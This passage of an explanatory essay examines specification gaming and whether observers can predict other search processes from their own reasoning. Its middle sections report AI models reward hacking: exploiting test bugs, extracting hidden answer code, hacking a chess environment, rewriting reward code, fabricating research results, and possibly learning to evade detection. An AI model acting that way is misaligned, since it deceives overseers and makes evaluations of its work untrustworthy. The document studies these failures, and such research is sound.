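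Such a fix works only if the next option in the ranking is acceptable. Suppose a delivery company learns that its routing program sends vans down a street past a school gate because that is the fastest way to the shop. The company bans the street, and the program switches to a lane that passes the school's other gate and takes ten seconds longer. The program still ranks routes only by travel time, and the lane is fast for the same reason the street was.

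Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* makes the general argument that if a process ranks option X highest, and someone adds a penalty intended to rule out everything like X, the process may settle on X′, the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that this can happen because the banned behaviour probably scored very well, or the process would not have arrived at it, and options that closely resemble it tend to score well too.

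Peter Krcah got results he hadn't foreseen when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high above the ground they raised the block that had started closest to it. This time evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and toppled head first, so that the foot of the pole swung high into the air. They scored nearly ten times as well as earlier creatures, although they didn't jump.

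Ofria also needed more than one attempt. He varied the test inputs as they varied in the normal environment, so the programs had no fixed signal to react to. Programs then evolved that performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and half of its copies would run faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

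Other patches worked the first time. Sims let each creature settle before he started measuring its speed, so height no longer gave it a head start. In another experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but the researchers always presented food and poison in turn, so the animals evolved to alternate between eating and refusing. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

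Sims's patch seems to have worked because it took away the energy that made every falling body score well, including bodies that had not evolved yet. Krcah changed which part of the body he measured, but a tall creature could still score well by falling. So the argument is a good reason to distrust bans on particular behaviours, but it doesn't show that every patch will fail. An observer can ask which feature gave the banned option its high score and whether other options still have it.

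Fixing one flaw can also expose others that have little in common with it. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model to calculate the energy. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but ended the collaboration when the next results broke a different physical law.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

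Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gathers several measurements of how often this happens, and they vary widely. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one general set of tasks but in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. OpenAI's o3 hacked a chess environment in 88% of runs when its opponent was too strong for it.

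*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models that could use software tools. The exploit rate was 0% for the newest Claude models and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Securing the test environments cut exploits by 87.7%, which supports the idea that removing the source of a high score works better than banning one way to get it.

Training, as well as the environment, affects how often models game a specification. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models, where one model in each pair had received reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. That training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%, and common countermeasures applied at the time of use did not eliminate it. This counts against reading Gao's comparison of two model sizes as a sign that better models are no more likely to exploit a measure.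 However, Gao's models were answering questions and could not edit files or run code.

In June 2026, reward hacking prevented METR from measuring the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on these tasks than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

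| How METR scored the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success mainly measures how well the model finds flaws in the test. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

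OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own account of the model, which R&D World quotes.

Based on two earlier studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on reward hacking consistent but weak. In one study, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. The models sometimes went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, though in less than 1% of cases. According to the review, the main uncertainty is whether models would do such things in natural conditions. METR's results are more direct evidence on this question because METR built its tasks to measure ability, not to provoke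 cheating.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's programs show that selection can produce this ability without any intention to deceive. His test deleted the fast mutants it could detect, so only undetectable ones survived.

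### Naming the exploit in advance

People predicted this kind of failure long before modern AI. Aouad and colleagues cite a 1960 article by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. According to its subtitle, learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers." But such a prediction is hard to get wrong, because after any disappointing result a critic can say that the search found a flaw in the measure.

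The prediction can be tested only if someone also measures what the designer wanted. Gao and colleagues measured this, and the prediction would have failed if their curves had kept rising. Their success shows that an observer can sometimes forecast how much harm strong selection will do without knowing which answers will cause it.

Lehman and colleagues' collection can't show how often the general prediction comes true. They asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions, so researchers had no reason to submit experiments in which creatures simply evolved to walk. They also warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Falling over, for example, seems an obvious solution once someone has explained how Sims scored the creatures.

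Recent cases have surprised specialists too. One investigator worked on METR's August 2026 report about AI agents that attacked another company during a test. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, she says she had expected the agents to be looking for the answers, but most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people wrote down the exploits they expected and researchers then ran the search to check. The closest work is a forecast of when a known exploit will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems in which they had deliberately left one of two loopholes. One let the model write its own version of the function that checked its answer. The other let it see a few example tests and write code that returned only the answers to those. The researchers wanted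 to predict the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts used the loophole.

How often a model used the loophole before training was not enough to predict how long it would take to reach the halfway point. Some models that used it more at the start took longer. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the size of each training step also mattered. With more attempts per problem, for example, a rare exploit was more likely to turn up early and earn a reward.

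Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the chance of a correct answer, a hack or anything else, and how a reward on one problem changes those chances on the others. They fitted it to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict eight new training plans for a larger one. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs of the same plan, because the timing varied so much from run to run. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, which delayed the point where hacks took over by 96.6% on average.

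This is an impressive result for a method that combines supply with selection, and it shows why supply alone can mislead. With the second loophole, genuine but wrong attempts that happened to pass the example tests were fairly common at first. Programs that simply listed the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. However, Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes beforehand and had written rules to detect them. The simulator cannot propose a third, and if a model had found one that the rules missed, its attempts would have counted as correct answers or as ordinary failures.

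## Whether one's own reasoning shows how another process searches

Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to real training runs before relying on its predictions. Someone who projects uses their own mind as the simulator, usually without any such check. To judge whether their mind is a good guide to another process, they need to know roughly how they think and whether the other process works the same way. Most people feel sure they know how they think, and psychologists have often tested whether they are right.

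### How well people explain their own choices

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier set one cord moving, as if by chance, while walking around the room. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other. They tended to say that the idea had just dawned on them, and slightly fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint under persistent questioning. Even they may have been guessing, because when Maier first showed some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord, all of them said that it had helped and that the moving cord had not.

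Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and many other experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to how they think. In one of their own, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they thought of in various categories. Nisbett and Wilson expected students who had memorised "ocean–moon" to be more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, cues like this raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mothers use it.

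About half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue, so some of these explanations may have been true. But hardly anyone named the cue, which accounted for the other half. The experiment matters for projection because it concerns why an option comes to mind, and that is the part of a search an observer most needs to compare with another process.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had affected them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this case have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to reveal. This is partly right, because a shopper may know that one pair seemed better without knowing why. But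 predicting a search depends mainly on knowing why an option seems better.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly have caused them, just as an outsider would. In a test of this, women read a long file about a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

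| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Outsiders could rely on the common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were practically worthless, and they still resembled the outsiders' guesses. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the exact values mean little. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from the comparison that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

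They admitted that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the results can't show that people are never right.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 of these trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real choices, and some people praised features that only the rejected face had.

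So people can build a convincing explanation from a result alone, even one they didn't choose, but this doesn't show that they explain their real choices in the same way. A few people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people detect some swaps without saying so.

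### Reporting steps and weights

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report information that they pay attention to and briefly hold in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head holds intermediate results, such as the 3 they carry and the 315 they get from 7 × 45, and can say them aloud as they go. But someone adding 3 and 4 simply remembers that the answer is 7, and cannot report how they remembered it.

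One piece of reasoning can include both steps that a person can report and steps that they can't. Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He correctly reported that step, but he didn't report how he had recalled his uncle's surname.

Ericsson and Simon say that recognising something familiar may take only a twentieth to a tenth of a second and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Practice also removes steps, as people come to do automatically what they once did deliberately. An expert who sees a good move at once may therefore have less to report than a beginner who works it out. When experimenters ask people about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon thought this explained many of the inaccurate reports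 in earlier studies.

They also showed that asking someone whether he or she used a particular intermediate goal can weaken the evidence, because the person can say yes without remembering anything. It is much better evidence if the person mentions the goal unprompted while thinking aloud.

However, a person thinking aloud can't mention an option that never occurs to them. If everyone in Yudkowsky's hungry tribe had spoken all their thoughts, a listener would have heard the humane proposals and no sign that others were missing.

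Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge when people chose between options on a screen. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers used statistical models to infer from the choices how much weight the person gave each feature, and whether they had used a shortcut such as deciding on one feature alone. People then reported their own weights and method.

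| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and calculated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Described their method fully correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Random guessing would have picked the correct method about 17% of the time. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and none of them predicted more than 0.80.

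These reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. Morris and colleagues showed each of a new group of observers all the choices one person had made, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, with an average correlation higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films. People with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when their background resembled the chooser's, which is evidence against the explanation that choosers relied on general knowledge of their own tastes.

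The conditions favoured self-knowledge. People were told at the start to notice how they were choosing, and in the studies of homes, about half used a single feature, so they only had to remember which one it was. The average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's own ratings of how introspective they were did not predict it, so feeling sure of one's method is little evidence of knowing it.

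*People confabulate with high confidence* could reconcile the two sets of results, because it links invented explanations to decisions with only weak internal support. Choosing between two strangers' faces may be such a decision, whereas someone who has made 100 choices using the same nine features has had plenty of time to settle on a rule.

Another difference is that Morris and colleagues supplied both options and all nine features, so participants didn't have to come up with any themselves. Maier's participants and the students who named detergents had to produce their own answers, and they couldn't say where those answers came from. So it seems people can often report how they weighed the options in front of them and which steps they took, but seldom why an option came to mind.

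### What language models can report about themselves

Researchers can check a language model's account of itself more directly than a person's, because they can measure and change the activity inside the network. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer's size, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

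The model's explanation matches how people write about addition, which is what the model learned from. It resembles the explanations of Nisbett and Wilson's students, who gave the reasons an outsider would have expected. The model's answer and explanation were both correct arithmetic, but anyone who inferred from the explanation that the model adds as people do on paper would have been wrong.

Models do better at reporting weights. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to give particular weights to different features when making decisions, then asked them to state those weights. Because the training had produced the weights, the researchers could check the reports. The reports were accurate, and further training made them more accurate, including for decisions that the researchers had not trained the models to make.

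Adam Morris worked on both studies, and the similarity to people suggests that models may observe their own decisions. But a model could correctly describe how much weight it gives each factor without doing so. Training might teach it a rule such as "size matters most" that guides both its choices and its reports.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey looked for a more direct kind of self-knowledge. He took a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Sometimes the model immediately said it did, then named the concept. Because it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, it could not have inferred the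 injection from its own words.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when there was none. Even a successful report can contain invented details. When a model described an injected thought as unusually intense, Lindsey thought the wording of the question might have encouraged it to embellish.

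Two later studies help interpret that 20%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on open-source models and examined a simpler explanation, that a model may detect something odd only because the injected concept makes the text it is reading seem unusual. Rivera and Africa (2026) gave models a little extra training and raised detection to as much as 95.5%. Those models correctly named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training, with no false alarms. The ability is evidently easy to improve, but a model that can detect an injected concept is still far from being able to explain how it searches for an answer.

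In more recent work from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how each pattern of activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a limited set of representations is available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic and unavailable for either.

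They compare this set to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information conscious in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of layers in the middle of the network. For an observer who only wants to predict a model, the division between reportable and automatic processing matters, and the question of consciousness can be left aside. This division looks much like Ericsson and Simon's, between what people hold in short-term memory and what they do automatically. If the model's method of adding 36 and 59 lies in the automatic part, which nobody seems to have checked, that would explain why it described the textbook method instead.

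### Different methods with the same answers

Even someone who knew exactly how they think could not assume that another process thinks the same way, and getting the same answers is weak evidence that it does. Researchers have studied this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. A person would probably add the numbers to get 14 and then subtract 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that small neural networks use other methods, which vary between networks.

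The Clock method treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is 240° round from the top and 6 is 180° round. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Other pairs that add to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, either towards 7 or, like the midpoint of 12 and 2, towards 1. The network can therefore get the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This works badly when the two numbers are almost opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks that use the Pizza method often run several imperfect copies of it at once.

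Zhong and colleagues found that the method a network learned switched sharply as they varied its width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input. An observer who saw only correct answers could not tell which method had produced them. But knowing the method would help predict mistakes, because a network using the Pizza method is likely to have the most trouble with numbers that are nearly opposite.

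*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are the same at a more abstract level. In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the network combines the groups to identify the correct one. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4.

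Whether two processes use the same method therefore depends on the level of detail at which they are described. The abstract description may be enough to predict what a network will answer, but predicting which sums will be hard for it requires the more detailed one. Neither description resembles what a person does, although anyone could have predicted the networks' correct answers by doing the sums. Projection works here because each sum has only one right answer. It would not be as reliable for a problem with many acceptable answers, because the method then helps to determine which one appears.

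### What different processes have in common

Different processes that act in the same world may still have to learn some of the same things. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that can pursue a wide range of goals well enough must have learned a model of its environment that predicts what its actions will lead to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where the agent cannot see everything and chance plays a part.

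The proof includes a method for recovering an agent's model. A simple case shows how an agent's choices can reveal what it expects. Suppose a faulty lift comes 80% of the time when someone presses the button, and we let a robot choose between two goals for its next ten presses: the lift comes at most six times, or it comes more than six times. A robot that always picks the goal it is likelier to achieve will choose "more than six". It will also choose "more than seven" over "at most seven", but it will choose "at most eight" over "more than eight". We can infer from this switch that the robot expects the lift to come about eight times in ten, without looking inside the robot or asking it anything.

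Projecting one's own reasoning onto another process is partly justified, because an observer can often use their own knowledge of the world to work out what a general agent will expect to happen. For example, an observer who knows that a bridge is closed can expect a capable driver heading across the river to take the closure into account, whether the driver is a person or a program.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent wants what the observer wants or thinks of the same options. Two agents with identical models of a city can have different destinations. A more capable agent may also choose an option because of consequences that the observer has never considered. The theorem applies only to general, goal-directed agents, so it gives no reason to think that natural selection, or a program that only adds numbers, has a model of the world.

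Chess provides some evidence that people can learn from a process that searches very differently from the way they do. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing itself. They kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn, and compared AlphaZero's games with human ones mathematically to check that the concepts were new. They then taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters, using example positions and parts of AlphaZero's search as explanation. All four played positions involving these concepts better than they had before.

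With only four players, practice at this kind of position could account for some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a person can understand at least some ideas that arose in a very different search. It is weaker evidence of how much of AlphaZero's play people could understand, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts they had already taught to another program.

The grandmasters' experience is evidence against relying on projection. They were among the best players alive and had presumably spent years imagining what strong opponents would do. Yet asking themselves what they would play had not led them to these ideas, which they learned only after researchers had found them inside AlphaZero.

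### What an observer has to examine

An observer who understands the world well and can solve the problem can therefore predict some of what a capable process will do without studying it. But the observer has to examine the process itself to learn which options it generates, how it ranks them and when it stops searching, because none of these follows from its capability. Of the three, people are least able to report how they generate their own options, which they would need to know to judge whether the process generates options in a similar way.

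An observer doesn't need a process's own explanation to study it. Morris and colleagues calculated each person's weights from 100 choices before comparing them with what the person said, and the same method could be used on an animal or a program that can't describe its reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices alone can't separate what an agent wants from how it plans. Choices are still often enough to predict the agent's next choice between similar options, but they don't show which options the process would produce on its own. To learn that, an observer has to let the process generate options and record how often each one appears.
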